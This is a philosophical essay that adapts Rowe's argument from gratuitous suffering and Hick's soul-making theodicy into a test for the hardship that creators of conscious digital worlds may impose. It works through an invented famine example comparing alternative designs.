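# Gratuitous suffering as a test of permissible hardship in digital worlds

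## From the problem of evil to a rule for creators

The problem of evil is the difficulty of reconciling the suffering in the world with a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Religious thinkers answer it with theodicies, which are accounts of why a good God would permit suffering. One of the best known is that hardship forms good character. Philosophers who doubt these accounts have developed fairly exact tests for them, and the same tests apply, with some changes, to anyone who builds a world with conscious beings in it.

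Suppose people learn to build digital worlds with conscious inhabitants. A community designs one, choosing both the nature of the inhabitants and their surroundings. Crops there fail every few years, and illness is common and sometimes very painful. The community could have left all this out. Its members say they want the inhabitants to become brave and patient, and that people who never face real difficulty grow up shallow.

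In this report's terms, the community is the creator, the inhabitants are created minds, and the crop failures and illnesses are designed hardship, which is suffering, or the risk of it, that a creator puts into a world or knowingly leaves there for a purpose. In this scenario, many such communities also exist, with very different values, and they govern themselves except for one common rule. That rule is a welfare floor, a minimum standard of treatment that every digital world must meet whatever its creator values. An enforcer that may be far more intelligent than any human applies it.

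Dainton's *Natural evil* starts from a novel by Iain Banks in which machines sustain virtual hells, where billions of conscious inhabitants suffer for vast stretches of subjective time. Those worlds are easy to judge, because any reasonable welfare floor would forbid them. The world with the failing crops is harder to judge, because its creator argues that difficulty makes people better, and it sometimes does.

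The debate over God supplies two ideas for testing such a defence. Suffering is gratuitous when someone could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse. It is dysteleological when it works against the purpose its defenders give for it, as when hardship meant to strengthen a person breaks them.

Banning conscious worlds outright would be simpler than setting a minimum standard for them. Dainton considers a related objection, that a benevolent God would never have allowed world-making technology given how badly people could misuse it, and replies that the inhabitants of most such worlds may well lead fulfilling lives. If so, a ban would give up a great deal of good to prevent the hellish worlds, which is the main reason to prefer a minimum standard.

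### Minds that can suffer

All of this assumes that created minds can suffer, though philosophers of mind disagree about whether a computer could have experiences. John Searle, for example, ties human consciousness to the biology of the brain. The question here is what creators may do if he is wrong.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that creators would have to treat simulated minds much as they treat people. In the chapter "Do simulated lives matter?" he imagines an intelligence agency that simulates complete human brains and tortures them to learn how humans react. Chalmers holds that this is horrific if the simulated people are conscious and suffer, but perhaps acceptable if they have no experiences. He thinks consciousness gives a being moral status, so that others have to take its welfare into account in their decisions. He also argues that a perfect simulation of a brain would have the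 same sort of consciousness as the original. So if consciousness is all that matters for moral status, a simulated human counts for as much as an ordinary one. Chalmers asks readers who find it absurd to weigh a human life against a few computer processes to suppose that we are the simulated ones, and to say whether our simulators could rightly kill five of us to save one of their own.

Chalmers later qualified part of this in *Sentience and Moral Status*, which allows that beings with no consciousness might still have some moral status. It also argues that conscious beings who feel neither pleasure nor pain would matter about as much as we do. Neither claim casts doubt on the moral status of beings that suffer, since Chalmers is confident that the capacity for feelings like pain is enough for moral status. A creator might fill part of a world with characters who behave like people but have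 no consciousness, so that a disaster that strikes them hurts nobody.

### Rowe's fawn and Hick's paradise

Older versions of the problem of evil aimed to show a contradiction. J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that God's power, God's goodness and the existence of evil could not all be real together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* distinguishes this logical problem from a more modest one, on which suffering is compatible with God's existence but counts as evidence against it. The American philosopher William Rowe published the best-known argument of the modest kind in 1979:

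1. There are cases of intense suffering that an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
2. An all-knowing, wholly good being would prevent any intense suffering it could, unless preventing it meant losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
3. So no all-powerful, all-knowing, wholly good being exists.

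The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether they are true. Most philosophers, including theists, accept the second premise. Some open theists reject it because they believe that God took a real risk in creating free creatures and that some pointless evil resulted.

Rowe supports the first premise with an example. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a distant forest and starts a fire. A fawn trapped in the fire is terribly burned and lies in agony for several days before it dies. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, points out that nobody credits fawns with free will, so the misuse of free will can't explain the suffering. An all-powerful being could have prevented the fire or let the fawn die at once. It is hard to think of any good that would require five days of agony rather than four.

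Rowe argued in 1979 that it is reasonable to believe the suffering was pointless, and more reasonable still given how much other suffering there is. He called it "an extraordinarily absurd idea" that an omnipotent being could not have prevented any of it without losing some greater good. But he never claimed to have proved that the suffering was pointless, and he granted that it might serve some good nobody has dreamed of.

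Theists have mostly attacked this first premise. Some offer a theodicy, naming the good that justifies the suffering. Others, the skeptical theists, hold that our failure to see a reason for allowing the suffering is poor evidence that God has none. In *Rowe's Arguments from Evil*, Oppy is inclined to disbelieve both replies, but he still considers Rowe's argument unsuccessful because people who accept either reply can reasonably reject the premise.

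The creator of the failing crops would probably defend them with the soul-making theodicy, which John Hick presents in *Philosophy of Religion* (1963). Hick complains that sceptics picture God as someone building a cage for a pet, who would naturally make it as comfortable as possible. On his view, which he traces to the early Christian writer Irenaeus, God made people unfinished, and they become good by freely grappling with the world's difficulties. Hick asks us to imagine a world that excluded all pain, where a murderer's knife would turn to paper and a child who fell from a height would float to the ground. Nobody would need to work. Nature could have no fixed laws, since it would have to change to prevent every accident, and without danger or need there would be no occasion for courage or generosity. Such a world might be delightful, but it would form no character. Hick does not think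 anyone can show that each particular pain does some good. He argues only that a world fit for soul-making must contain real dangers of some kind, even if they differ from ours.

If Hick is right, the creator of the failing crops has an excuse for not building a paradise, but still has none for any particular illness.

### A creator known to exist

Rowe reasons from suffering that seems pointless to the absence of a good God. An enforcer has no use for that conclusion. The creator plainly exists, and the enforcer has to decide whether what the creator did is permissible. Rowe's argument can be rewritten for the purpose:

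1. This world contains suffering that its creator could have prevented without losing a greater good or allowing something equally bad or worse.
2. A creator may not put such suffering into a world, or knowingly leave it there.
3. So this creator has done something impermissible.

The first premise is still a factual claim, though now about what one particular community could have done. The second has changed more, from Rowe's description of how a perfectly good being would behave to a rule. The rule needs its own defence, because people are often free to do less than the best. Parents let their children put up with many small miseries that achieve nothing, and people generally accept this. Someone could agree with everything Rowe says about God and still want the rule to cover only severe suffering. Rowe limited his own argument to intense suffering, and a welfare floor might sensibly do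 the same.

In a passage Oppy quotes, Dostoyevsky describes a plan to make humanity happy at last that requires torturing one small child to death, and then asks, "would you consent to be the architect on those conditions?" Oppy thinks that whatever justifies a child's suffering must be a good for that child, though he notes that other philosophers deny this. Soul-making often satisfies Oppy's condition, since the person who suffers is supposed to be the one who improves. But a creator might also say that the inhabitants learn compassion by nursing sick neighbours, in which case the neighbours suffer to improve someone else's character.

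Philosophers have so far connected simulated worlds with the problem of evil mainly to explain the world we live in. Dainton suggests that theists can blame apparent natural evils, such as earthquakes and diseases, on simulators who are neither all-powerful nor all-knowing nor maximally good. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, treats the same evils as evidence that we are not in a simulation, because simulators would probably be too benevolent to allow them. Facal also observes that the problem of evil applies to any "world-making figure" responsible for pointless suffering, not only to a deity.

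Unlike God, a finite world-maker has limited power. Theists usually take omnipotence to cover anything logically possible that is consistent with God's nature, so nobody can defend God by saying that a gentler world was too hard to engineer. A community that creates a world can offer that defense, and sometimes it will be true. Its limits are mostly in money, hardware and above all foresight, rather than inside the simulation, because someone who wrote the whole program can alter nearly anything in it, as Facal points out, drawing on Chalmers. Dainton notes that beings who are not omniscient may be able to find out how a complex world will develop only by building it and waiting. A creator may therefore not know whether milder winters would have produced the same patience, and if the inhabitants are conscious, waiting to find out has victims too. The fair comparison is with attainable goods,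 meaning those this creator could bring about with the means available, and much then depends on whether it could have done so more gently.

Limited power can also count against a creator. A theist can argue that the good in an afterlife makes up for a ruined life. To make the same argument, a community that creates a digital world has to build that afterlife and keep it running.

No one has to presume that the creator is good, either. Rowe allows that a person with strong independent grounds for believing in God may reasonably conclude that some unknown good justifies the fawn's suffering. We have no comparable grounds for trusting a community that owns a lot of computers. Facal offers a general reason to expect benevolence, arguing that only cooperative civilizations could build such simulations and that cooperation breeds concern for others, which tends to widen over time. Facal cites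 the abolition of slavery and the rise of animal welfare movements. This seems a weak reason to trust any particular creator. Civilizations may become more benevolent on the whole, but the enforcer deals with single communities, and Facal concedes that a civilization that prohibited simulations might be unable to make everyone obey.

The enforcer can also ask the creator for its reasons. Theists sometimes compare God to loving parents whose sick child cannot understand why it is in hospital. Rowe thinks the comparison weakens their case, because loving parents do all they can to comfort the child, while many people have suffered horribly without any sense of God's concern. A human creator has even less excuse for saying that its reasons are beyond our understanding. It can hand over its designs and explain which alternatives it tried and why it dropped them. Its records should be good, since,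 as Facal remarks, a simulation that nobody could read would defeat almost any purpose its builders had. But the creator might lie, or sincerely believe an untested claim that hardship builds character.

### God's duties and ours

If similar tests apply to God and to human creators, opinions about one case bear on opinions about the other. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, shows this with the creation of artificial general intelligence, probably the closest people could come to God's position as creator. If we judge that humans would have a duty to promote the well-being of an artificial general intelligence they created, applying that judgment to God makes the problem of evil more pressing. Some philosophers believe that God has no such duty to us, because nothing requires a perfect being to promote human well-being. If they are right, it seems that humans would have no such duty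 to the minds they make. Brecka applies the same reasoning to what creatures owe their creators. If artificial minds would not have to worship us, that is some evidence that any duty to worship God does not come from God's having created us.

Brecka grants that God is very different from humans, but wants philosophers to look closely at any case where their intuitions about the two diverge. A theist can sometimes excuse God and still condemn the community with the failing crops by pointing to something human creators lack, such as perfect knowledge of what each hardship will lead to. It is much harder to argue that God may treat people however God likes because God made them, while denying the community the same right.

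Even if creators had no special duties to their creations, the community would still have obligations to them. It is wrong to torture strangers, whom one did not create, and Chalmers likewise holds that simulators' power to kill us would not make it right for them to do so. A welfare floor could be based on this ordinary duty alone, since it binds everyone, including creators.

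## What makes suffering gratuitous

An enforcer can apply a rule against gratuitous suffering only if "gratuitous" has a definite meaning. Philosophers have defined it in several ways, and the same suffering can be gratuitous under one definition but not under another. A hypothetical example with invented figures makes the differences easier to see.

A community creates a world of 1,000 minds and puts famines into it to teach courage and mutual care. It chooses design A, under which 100 inhabitants starve severely. Sixty of them grow in character, and the famine breaks the other 40. Under design B, the community would have capped the shortages so that 100 inhabitants went hungry but nobody starved. Of these, 58 would have grown, 5 would have broken, and 37 would have come through much as they were.

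Suppose the same 100 people suffer under both designs, the 58 who grow under B would also grow under A, and the 5 who break under B would also break under A. Three inhabitants can then represent most of the others. Ruth grows under either design. Nora is one of the two people who grow only under A, because hunger alone leaves her unchanged. Tom breaks under A but would suffer no lasting harm under B.

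### Rowe's three conditions

Rowe's definition of gratuitous suffering condenses three conditions about a wholly good, all-knowing being. Pruss (2026), in *Rowe's argument from evil revisited*, sets them out roughly like this:

1. There is a greater good that the being can obtain only by permitting this evil.
2. There is a greater good that the being can obtain only by permitting either this evil or some other that is equally bad or worse.
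3. The being can prevent this evil only by permitting some other that is equally bad or worse.

An evil is gratuitous if none of the three conditions holds. Pruss points out that condition 1 is redundant. If God cannot obtain a good without permitting this evil, then God cannot obtain it without permitting either this evil or one just as bad, so condition 2 holds whenever condition 1 does.

Read literally, condition 2 covers more suffering than it seems to. Nora can grow only if she starves, so the community can obtain her growth only by permitting starvation as painful as Tom's. If her growth is a great enough good, condition 2 then holds for Tom's pain too, although his starving does nothing for Nora. Rowe is very unlikely to have meant this. The condition makes sense for cases in which sparing one person would force someone else to suffer as much. Internet Infidels' *Evil and Skeptical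 Theism* (2012) notes that, in such cases, replacing an evil is not the same as preventing it. The community could have spared Tom without starving anyone in his place, so on the sensible reading condition 2 does not justify permitting his pain.

The phrase "there is a greater good" is also ambiguous, since it could cover only goods that actually exist or possible goods as well. Pruss imagines that God gives Alice a free choice between a great moral good and a tiny moral evil. She will very probably choose the good, but God cannot guarantee it, and she chooses the evil. God could have prevented the evil only by denying her the choice, but the great good of her freely choosing well never comes about. If Rowe meant only actual goods, Alice's small wrong is gratuitous, which seems the wrong conclusion. Pruss long regarded this as a counterexample to Rowe, but now thinks it more charitable to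 take Rowe to mean possible goods.

Tom's position is similar to Alice's, in that he might have become braver and did not. His starvation is gratuitous if only actual goods count, but the courage he never gained may excuse it if possible goods count too. Creators can seldom foresee how each inhabitant will respond, so they will prefer to count possible goods. But that standard is very lenient, since almost any cruelty gives its victim some chance of responding bravely. *Evil and Skeptical Theism* offers a middle course for people who doubt that God can foresee free choices, on which an opportunity for good can justify an evil only if the person is more likely than not to take it. Under design A, 60 of the 100 who starve grow, so if the community knew nothing special about Tom, his chances were favourable. His chances would still have been favourable under B, at 58 in 100, so the community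 could have spared him starvation without taking his opportunity away. His starvation is therefore gratuitous on this definition.

Pruss also describes cases that slip past all three of Rowe's conditions. Suppose that an evil with a value of −11 makes possible a good worth 10, and that God can prevent the evil only by permitting a different one worth −3. The good is not greater than the evil, and the other evil is not as bad, so none of the conditions holds. Yet permitting the evil gives a total of −1, and preventing it gives −3. Pruss therefore suggests a simpler test. An evil escapes the charge of being gratuitous if some possible scenario in which God permits it is at least as good as every possible scenario in which God prevents it. (Pruss assumes that all the values are comparable, and that having neither a good nor an evil beats having both when they exactly cancel out.)

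If A and B are the only possible designs, and B is better overall, all the starvation in A is gratuitous by this test, including Nora's. A third design, C, would cap the shortages for everyone except Nora and the other person who responds only to starvation. If their growth is worth what they go through, C is better than B. The best scenario then includes Nora's starvation, so hers is no longer gratuitous, even though the community built A. Tom's still is, because starving him would only make C worse. But to build C, the community would have to know in advance which two people need to starve. God might know that, but an ordinary creator probably couldn't build C. Whether Nora's starvation is gratuitous therefore depends on what the creator knows, even if what happens to her is the same.

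### The suffering and the decision to allow it

Allowing suffering may serve a purpose even when the suffering itself does not, so *God and Gratuitous Evil (Part I)* (Kraay, 2016) gives two definitions of gratuitous evil. Under the first, an evil is gratuitous if its occurrence is not necessary for some sufficiently greater good. Under the second, which Kraay adapts from the philosopher William Hasker, an evil is gratuitous if God knows beforehand that preventing it would certainly or probably make the world better overall.

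Kraay, in *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, borrows an example from Bruce Russell. A mother lets her son go out with his friends when he should be resting an injured ankle. His pain does nobody any good, but letting him go gives him the freedom to make his own decisions, sensible or not. She could not give him that freedom if she kept him at home.

Suppose, similarly, that one inhabitant of the famine world hoards grain and a neighbour goes without. The neighbour's extra hunger serves no purpose, so it is gratuitous on the definition based on occurrence. It is not gratuitous on the definition based on permission if the community could prevent hoarding only by controlling what the inhabitants choose, and this would make their world worse. Even then, on Kraay's account, the hoarding was not necessary for a greater good, because God is not the only one who can prevent an evil. The hoarder could have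 shared the grain, with a better result for everyone.

The two definitions can also give different verdicts in the opposite case, because only the permission definition depends on what the creator knew in advance. A community might have good reason to expect a famine to do only harm, include it anyway, and find that it produced some great good that nothing else could have produced. The suffering was necessary, but it was still gratuitous by the permission definition. That seems the right standard for a rule of conduct, since creators have to act on forecasts. Much then depends on how confident the forecast must be. In *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, Kraay quotes Hasker's threshold as "certain or extremely probable". A community that thinks it 70 percent likely that its world would be better without the famine would break a rule with a threshold of "probable", but perhaps not one with Hasker's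 threshold.

The appeal to freedom is a weaker justification for designed hardship than for hardship that inhabitants cause one another. The mother did not injure her son's ankle, but the community wrote the crop failures into its world and could have capped them without overriding anyone's choices.

### One victim or another

Defenders of a hardship often concede that a particular person did not have to suffer, but insist that somebody did. In *Gratuitous Evil Unmotivated*, a reply to Kirk MacGregor, Inman (2013) shows that "gratuitous" is ambiguous on this point. An evil is token-gratuitous if permitting that very evil is not necessary for a greater good or for preventing an evil at least as bad. It is type-gratuitous if permitting either that evil or some other, equally bad or worse, is not necessary for either purpose. An evil can therefore be token-gratuitous without being type-gratuitous.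 Inman's example is the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. God may not have needed that particular tsunami, but a stable natural order in which people can act freely may require some disasters as bad.

MacGregor argued that gratuitous evil clearly exists, citing mosquito bites, shaving cuts and the individual distressing thoughts of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Inman replies that these examples show at most that some evils are token-gratuitous, while the usual argument against God depends on type-gratuitous evils.

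Hasker makes a related point with an analogy, which Kraay reports in *Theism, Pro-Theism, Hasker, and Gratuitous Evil*. Any one member of an audience could stop clapping without spoiling the applause, but if nobody clapped there would be no applause. Similarly, each instance of an evil might be dispensable even though the whole class is not.

A rule that forbade every token-gratuitous hardship would forbid nearly all random hardship, because a different victim would almost always have served the same purpose. The type reading is more reasonable for a welfare floor, and it gives the community a possible defence. Perhaps nobody learns to care for others unless someone nearby is in need, and that person happened to be Tom. But this defence works only if someone had to suffer as badly as Tom did. Design B produces nearly as much growth from hunger, so at most the two extra cases could depend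 on anyone starving. This argument does not address whether there is a smallest amount of hunger that would be enough.

### Necessity and proportionality

Suffering must meet two conditions to be justified by its results. In *Excessive Gratuitous Evil*, Kraay says that there must be no way of getting the good with less suffering (necessity), and that the good must be valuable enough to justify it (proportionality).

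Inman illustrates necessity with a child who has advanced cancer. Parents may put the child through chemotherapy, but not if a pill would cure the disease just as well. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* illustrates proportionality with someone who can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the person about to inflict it. Killing is necessary but far out of proportion to the pinch, so the victim must put up with being pinched. McMahan explains that we judge whether a defensive act is necessary by comparing it with other means to the same end, and whether it is proportionate by comparing it with doing nothing.

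We test proportionality by comparing design A with a world without famine and asking whether 60 cases of growth are worth 100 people starving and 40 of them breaking. We test necessity by comparing A with B. Rowe's definition partly covers both demands, because it requires the good to be "greater" as well as otherwise unobtainable. But "greater" may be too weak. Kraay suggests that a good that only just outweighs the suffering may not be enough, and *God and gratuitous evil* (Oliveira 2023) likewise distinguishes goods that merely outweigh an evil from "worthwhile" goods that justify allowing it.

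The two lost cases of growth create a problem for necessity. On the simple view, harm is necessary if nothing less harmful would achieve the same result. Sixty people grow under A and only 58 under B, so B does not achieve the same result, and A's harm counts as necessary because A is the least harmful available way to get 60. The same would be true if 59 people grew under B.

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, considers it an important mistake to hold the result fixed in this way. Suppose a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break one of her ribs, with a 0.85 chance. If only equally effective alternatives count, he may kill her to improve his chance by 0.05. Counting "similarly effective" alternatives would help in this case, but the same problem would return wherever the limit of similarity was set. Lazar proposes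 comparing the options in pairs and asking whether the extra harm in one brings enough extra benefit. If one option inflicts 10 units of harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second inflicts five more units to avert four more. Those five extra units are unnecessary, even though the second option is more effective.

Choosing A over B gains two cases of growth, but it also breaks 35 more people and makes 100 people starve who would otherwise only have gone hungry. Nora could fairly complain that B would have left her a lesser person. Still, it is very hard to believe that her growth and one other person's are worth 35 broken lives, as the community would have to believe to justify A. The answer would be less clear if B had produced only 20 cases of growth. The community would then be weighing 40 people's growth against 35 people's ruin, and nobody could settle that without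 saying how much growth is worth.

Lazar thinks we should give an attacker's interests less weight than the defender's, but not those of a bystander who has nothing to do with the threat. Tom has threatened nobody, so the community lacks the defender's reason for giving his interests less weight. McMahan accepts that significantly less harm to bystanders can outweigh a slightly lower chance of success, and the inhabitants have at least as strong a claim as bystanders to have harm to them weighed this way.

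On Lazar's account, then, the starvation in A was unnecessary. A definition of gratuitous suffering based on this account gives a more precise answer than a yes or no for the whole world. Only part of Ruth's suffering was gratuitous. She needed to go hungry to grow, but she gained nothing more from starving. Nora did gain something more from starving, but too little to justify a policy of starving 100 people.

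Comparing options in pairs also tests proportionality, provided that one of the options is to do no harm. The community can always leave famines out, so even design B must be compared with a world without them. It is justified only if 58 cases of growth are worth 100 people's hunger and 5 people's ruin.

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person. If someone shoots an attacker without knowing that a hidden button would have raised an impenetrable barrier, the shooting was still necessary on the evidence. A community that had no way of discovering B could make a similar defense, though the defense would be weaker for a community that never looked.

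### Severe, undeserved and unwanted suffering

Suffering can be extreme, unfair or forced on someone without being gratuitous, though people often use the word to mean any of these. Rhoda (2010), in *Gratuitous evil and divine providence*, quotes Hasker's remark that there is "no necessary connection between the seriousness of an evil and its gratuitousness". For example, a stubbed toe may be entirely gratuitous, while months of chemotherapy may not be gratuitous at all. Philosophers use a separate term, horrendous evil, for the worst cases. Marilyn Adams, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines horrendous evils as those that give us reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who suffers or commits them could be a great good to that person on the whole. What happened to Tom may well be horrendous, but that alone does not make it gratuitous.

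Whether someone deserves to suffer is also separate from whether the suffering is gratuitous. A child with cancer has done nothing to deserve painful treatment, but the treatment may still be necessary. A grain thief might deserve a punishment that does nobody any good, and that punishment would be gratuitous unless justice itself counts as a good.

Kraay mentions the suffering that athletes accept in training, which few people would hold against God. But an athlete can consent to a painful exercise that turns out to be useless, and small children need some painful treatments that they are too young to consent to. Consent may remove a person's complaint without making the suffering necessary. If a creator forces someone through a useful hardship, that person may have a serious complaint, and a welfare floor that prohibited only gratuitous suffering would not address it.

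### Whose goods, and compared with what

The definitions so far do not specify who must receive the good that justifies the suffering. Some philosophers apply a condition like Oppy's to every human sufferer and add that the benefit must defeat the harm. In *Theism, Pro-Theism, Hasker, and Gratuitous Evil*, Kraay points out that this requirement and a ban on gratuitous evil are logically independent. For example, Ruth benefits from her ordeal, perhaps enough to make up for it, yet its severity was gratuitous because B would have given her the same benefit. Conversely, suppose that only the sight of Tom's collapse could have moved his neighbours to organise relief, and that this was a greater good. His starvation would not be gratuitous by Rowe's definition, even though Tom himself would have gained nothing.

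Adding up the goods and harms of a whole world can also hide how they are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Evil* compares two ways of distributing the same billion units of suffering. Spread over trillions of people whose lives are otherwise ecstatically happy, they hardly seem to raise a problem. If they all fall on one innocent person whose whole life is agony, the problem is very serious. People who deny that we must always produce the best total may also think it wrong to break Tom for his neighbours' sake, whatever the total.

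It is equally unclear which alternatives count. McMahan explains that even "doing nothing" can be hard to specify, because an agent who does not do one thing will do another. One proposal is to compare an act with whatever the agent would most likely have done otherwise. McMahan objects that a war would then count as proportionate if it did less harm than a genocide the state would otherwise have carried out. By the same reasoning, a community could excuse design A by saying that its next choice was a world of constant torture.

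Pruss's test avoids this by considering every possible scenario without the suffering. But then the famine world has to be compared with every other world the community could have run on the same hardware, including contented ones where nobody needs much courage. McMahan denies that judging proportionality requires comparing entire possible worlds, and he judges necessity by considering other means to the same end. An enforcer who followed McMahan would let the community keep its aim of teaching courage and care, and would ask whether the aim was worth the suffering and whether a gentler way could achieve it. Design B might well pass this test. On Pruss's wider comparison, even the hunger in B is gratuitous if the community could have made a contented world that was better overall.

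## Hardship that breaks the person it was meant to improve

Starvation broke Tom, although the community said its famines were meant to improve people. John Hick, whose soul-making theodicy the community borrows, knew that hardship often breaks people and discusses this at length in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966).

Hick takes up David Hume's complaint that the useful parts of nature keep going to extremes. Rain waters the crops, but often too much or too little falls. Hick thinks that character needs real difficulties, but he asks whether people also have to die by the thousand in famines, or in earthquakes that destroy so many lives in a single night. Such harms seem to him to go far beyond anything that could train character. He describes a lively, intelligent woman whose brain disease destroys her personality, so that she no longer recognises her closest relatives and lives in an institution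 until she dies young. In such cases he can see no gain for the victim's soul or anyone else's.

Hick acknowledges that some people come through a calamity better than they were. Selfish people learn compassion and weak people find strength. But nobody knows how often this happens, and affliction can also crush a person's character and destroy whatever virtues they had. Hick ends the chapter by conceding that, as far as we can see, soul-making fails in our world at least as often as it succeeds. Design A has a better success rate than that, since more of the starving grow than break under it.

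Hick's word for such suffering is "dysteleological", from the Greek *telos*, a purpose or end. He used it broadly. EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* defines it as misery that is unjust, undeserved, unnecessary or excessive, which includes gratuitous suffering and much else. The word is more useful for judging creators if we reserve it for suffering that works against its stated purpose. If the community wanted Tom to become braver and more caring, and starving left him more fearful and less able to care about anyone, his suffering was dysteleological. Under design B, hunger leaves the 37 people much as they were, so their suffering isn't dysteleological in this narrower sense.

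In this narrower sense, suffering can be dysteleological only if someone has claimed a purpose for it. If a community starved its inhabitants for entertainment and never claimed to improve their character, breaking them would not defeat its purpose. The community's conduct would still be appalling, and the suffering would almost certainly be gratuitous.

### Breaking someone and hurting them for nothing

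Gratuitous and dysteleological suffering often go together, as they do in Tom's case under design A. But either can occur without the other.

| | Gratuitous | Not gratuitous |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the sufferer** | Tom starves and breaks. Design B would have spared him any lasting harm, and nobody gains from his ruin. | Tom starves and breaks. Only the sight of his collapse could have moved his neighbours to organise relief, and the relief is a great enough good. |
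| **Does not break the sufferer** | Ruth starves and grows. Hunger would have done her just as much good. | Ruth goes hungry and grows. Nothing milder would have had this effect, and her growth is worth the hunger. |

A rule that protected only people whom hardship breaks would not protect Ruth, however pointless the extra pain of starving was. A rule that prohibited only gratuitous suffering could allow Tom's ruin if his neighbours gained enough from it. But the community said that the famine was for the benefit of those who starved, so to use this defence it would have to change its claim and say that Tom starved for the benefit of others.

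The two charges also need different evidence. Finding out whether starvation broke Tom requires comparing him with his earlier self and judging how he would have developed without it. To judge whether the starvation was gratuitous, someone has to compare design A with other designs that the community may never have built.

### Hick's appeal to mystery

Hick doesn't try to explain destructive suffering case by case. He rejects the idea that all victims are being punished for their sins. He also rejects an old theory that fallen angels have corrupted nature, partly because scientists find the same laws at work everywhere. He has no other theory to offer, so he appeals to mystery.

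Hick argues that a world with room for compassion and unselfishness must contain suffering that seems random and undeserved, and that nobody can explain. He asks us to imagine a world that contains pain and danger, but where everyone can see that each instance of suffering is either a just punishment or useful training. People there would feel little pity, because every sufferer would be like a criminal serving a fair sentence or a patient undergoing a painful treatment that will cure her, and we don't think we ought to rescue either. They would also stop doing what is right for its own sake, since nobody could separate a good act from the reward that promptly followed it.

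The philosopher Roland Puccetti attacked the book in 1967. Hick replied in *God, Evil and Mystery* (1968) that Puccetti's summary of the appeal to mystery left out an essential part of the theodicy.

D. Z. Phillips, another philosopher of religion, objected that theodicies of this kind spoil the compassion they praise. Someone who treats a neighbour's misery as a chance to improve his own character isn't really attending to the neighbour. Hick's book offers a way to answer this. Hick values only what people do to overcome suffering, not the suffering itself, and the ignorance he defends lets them help simply because someone is in trouble. That may clear the inhabitants of the famine world, who need never think of Tom as a chance to improve themselves, but it doesn't clear the community, which planned the famine to give them that chance.

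Compassion needs suffering that is undeserved and bad for the person who suffers, and hunger is already both. So the community would have trouble defending Tom's ruin with Hick's answer, that it left room for compassion because it made no sense. Under design B the shortages still strike people who have done nothing wrong, and a woman who shares her grain isn't, as far as she knows, depriving anyone of a useful lesson. Hick, who mentions earthquakes and mining accidents, might reply that people are often most generous in dramatic disasters. That may well be true, but the community would then be ruining Tom to make his neighbours more generous than hunger would have made them.

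The argument also depends more on what people believe about suffering than on how much of it there is. *Soul-making and social progress* (Hemmingsen, 2019) quotes a restatement by Rowe in which people make no effort to relieve suffering because they all know, or reasonably believe, that every bit of it is deserved or needed for someone's growth. If they didn't know this, they would presumably go on helping. A creator that controls the weather could therefore secretly stop each famine before it broke people, while letting the shortages still look unplanned.

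This would mean deceiving the inhabitants about something important, and after a few centuries they might work it out from the harvest records. I doubt they would lose much compassion if they did.

Even if someone knew that no shortage would ever ruin her neighbour, she would still have a good reason to feed him, because hunger is miserable. Parents comfort a sick child even though they know that most childhood illnesses pass.

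The appeal to mystery also gives the community no reason to keep the enforcer uninformed. Even if the inhabitants' compassion depends on their not knowing why they suffer, an enforcer outside their world can know without making any of them less kind. If a world does need some inexplicable suffering, someone would still have to decide how much by weighing the harms against the benefits, as EBSCO points out. The harms of design A include 40 broken people.

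### Dangers a creator could leave out

Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, accepts that Hick has a plausible explanation of why a good God would allow some evil, but objects to the amount and kind of evil in the world. He imagines preparing a playroom for two children he loves. He could pad every surface, feed them ice cream all day and leave films running. He could provide a fairly neutral room with toys such as a ball and bat, which are safe if the children use them responsibly but dangerous if one of them gets angry. Or he could poison their food every so often, so that one of them falls very ill or dies. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room would be a poor place to grow up, but he doesn't think this is a reason to choose the poison. To him, a world where cancer and earthquakes kill people arbitrarily looks like the room with the poison, and such evils may be "soul-crushing"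 instead of soul-making.

Hick could answer that cancer is more like a by-product of the stable laws any serious world needs than like poison slipped into a meal. This answer is weaker for the community with the famines, which could have written milder crop failures that followed equally regular laws. The room with the bat isn't safe either, since one child can badly injure the other. Leaving out famine would not stop the inhabitants from breaking one another, but it would remove one cause of ruin that the community itself had introduced.

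Earp also objects to how unevenly evil falls. Some people suffer one disaster after another until they despair or kill themselves, while others meet hardly any. Hick holds that soul-making happens within each individual life, so a child who dies of cancer has no chance to complete it. He therefore can't reply that the differences even out over the centuries as the human race learns from its troubles, and he thinks people probably lived on much the same moral plane four thousand years ago anyway.

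A rise in average courage also fails to justify Tom's suffering if the community defended the famine as good for each person who went through it. The community may not have known in advance that he would break, but it could have watched him and sent food when he began to break down. Hick's God stays hidden so that people can come to faith freely. Most communities would have no such reason to hold back, and they could deliver grain in a way that looked ordinary.

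### If the inhabitants end the famine

Suppose the inhabitants breed a hardier grain and dig reservoirs, and after several generations nobody starves any more. Most people would call this progress. Hemmingsen argues that Hick would have to oppose it, at least beyond a certain point, because Hick thinks people need adversity to develop good character.

Hick might say that no society will ever get rid of all adversity. People will still fall ill and have accidents, and once they stop worrying about food they may quarrel more. Hemmingsen answers that it would be very odd to say we shouldn't abolish disease if we could, and that if a society with less suffering can form character just as well, a good God should have started us in it.

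A subtler idea of progress is that suffering becomes better distributed, so that everyone faces the amount that best helps them grow and nobody faces enough to break them. Hick's own argument about compassion implies that people who knew they lived in such a world would stop helping each other, even though it seems to be the world a believer in soul-making should want. Hemmingsen argues that if this is a reason for God not to create such a world, it is equally a reason for us not to bring it about, because the consequences are the same whoever does it.

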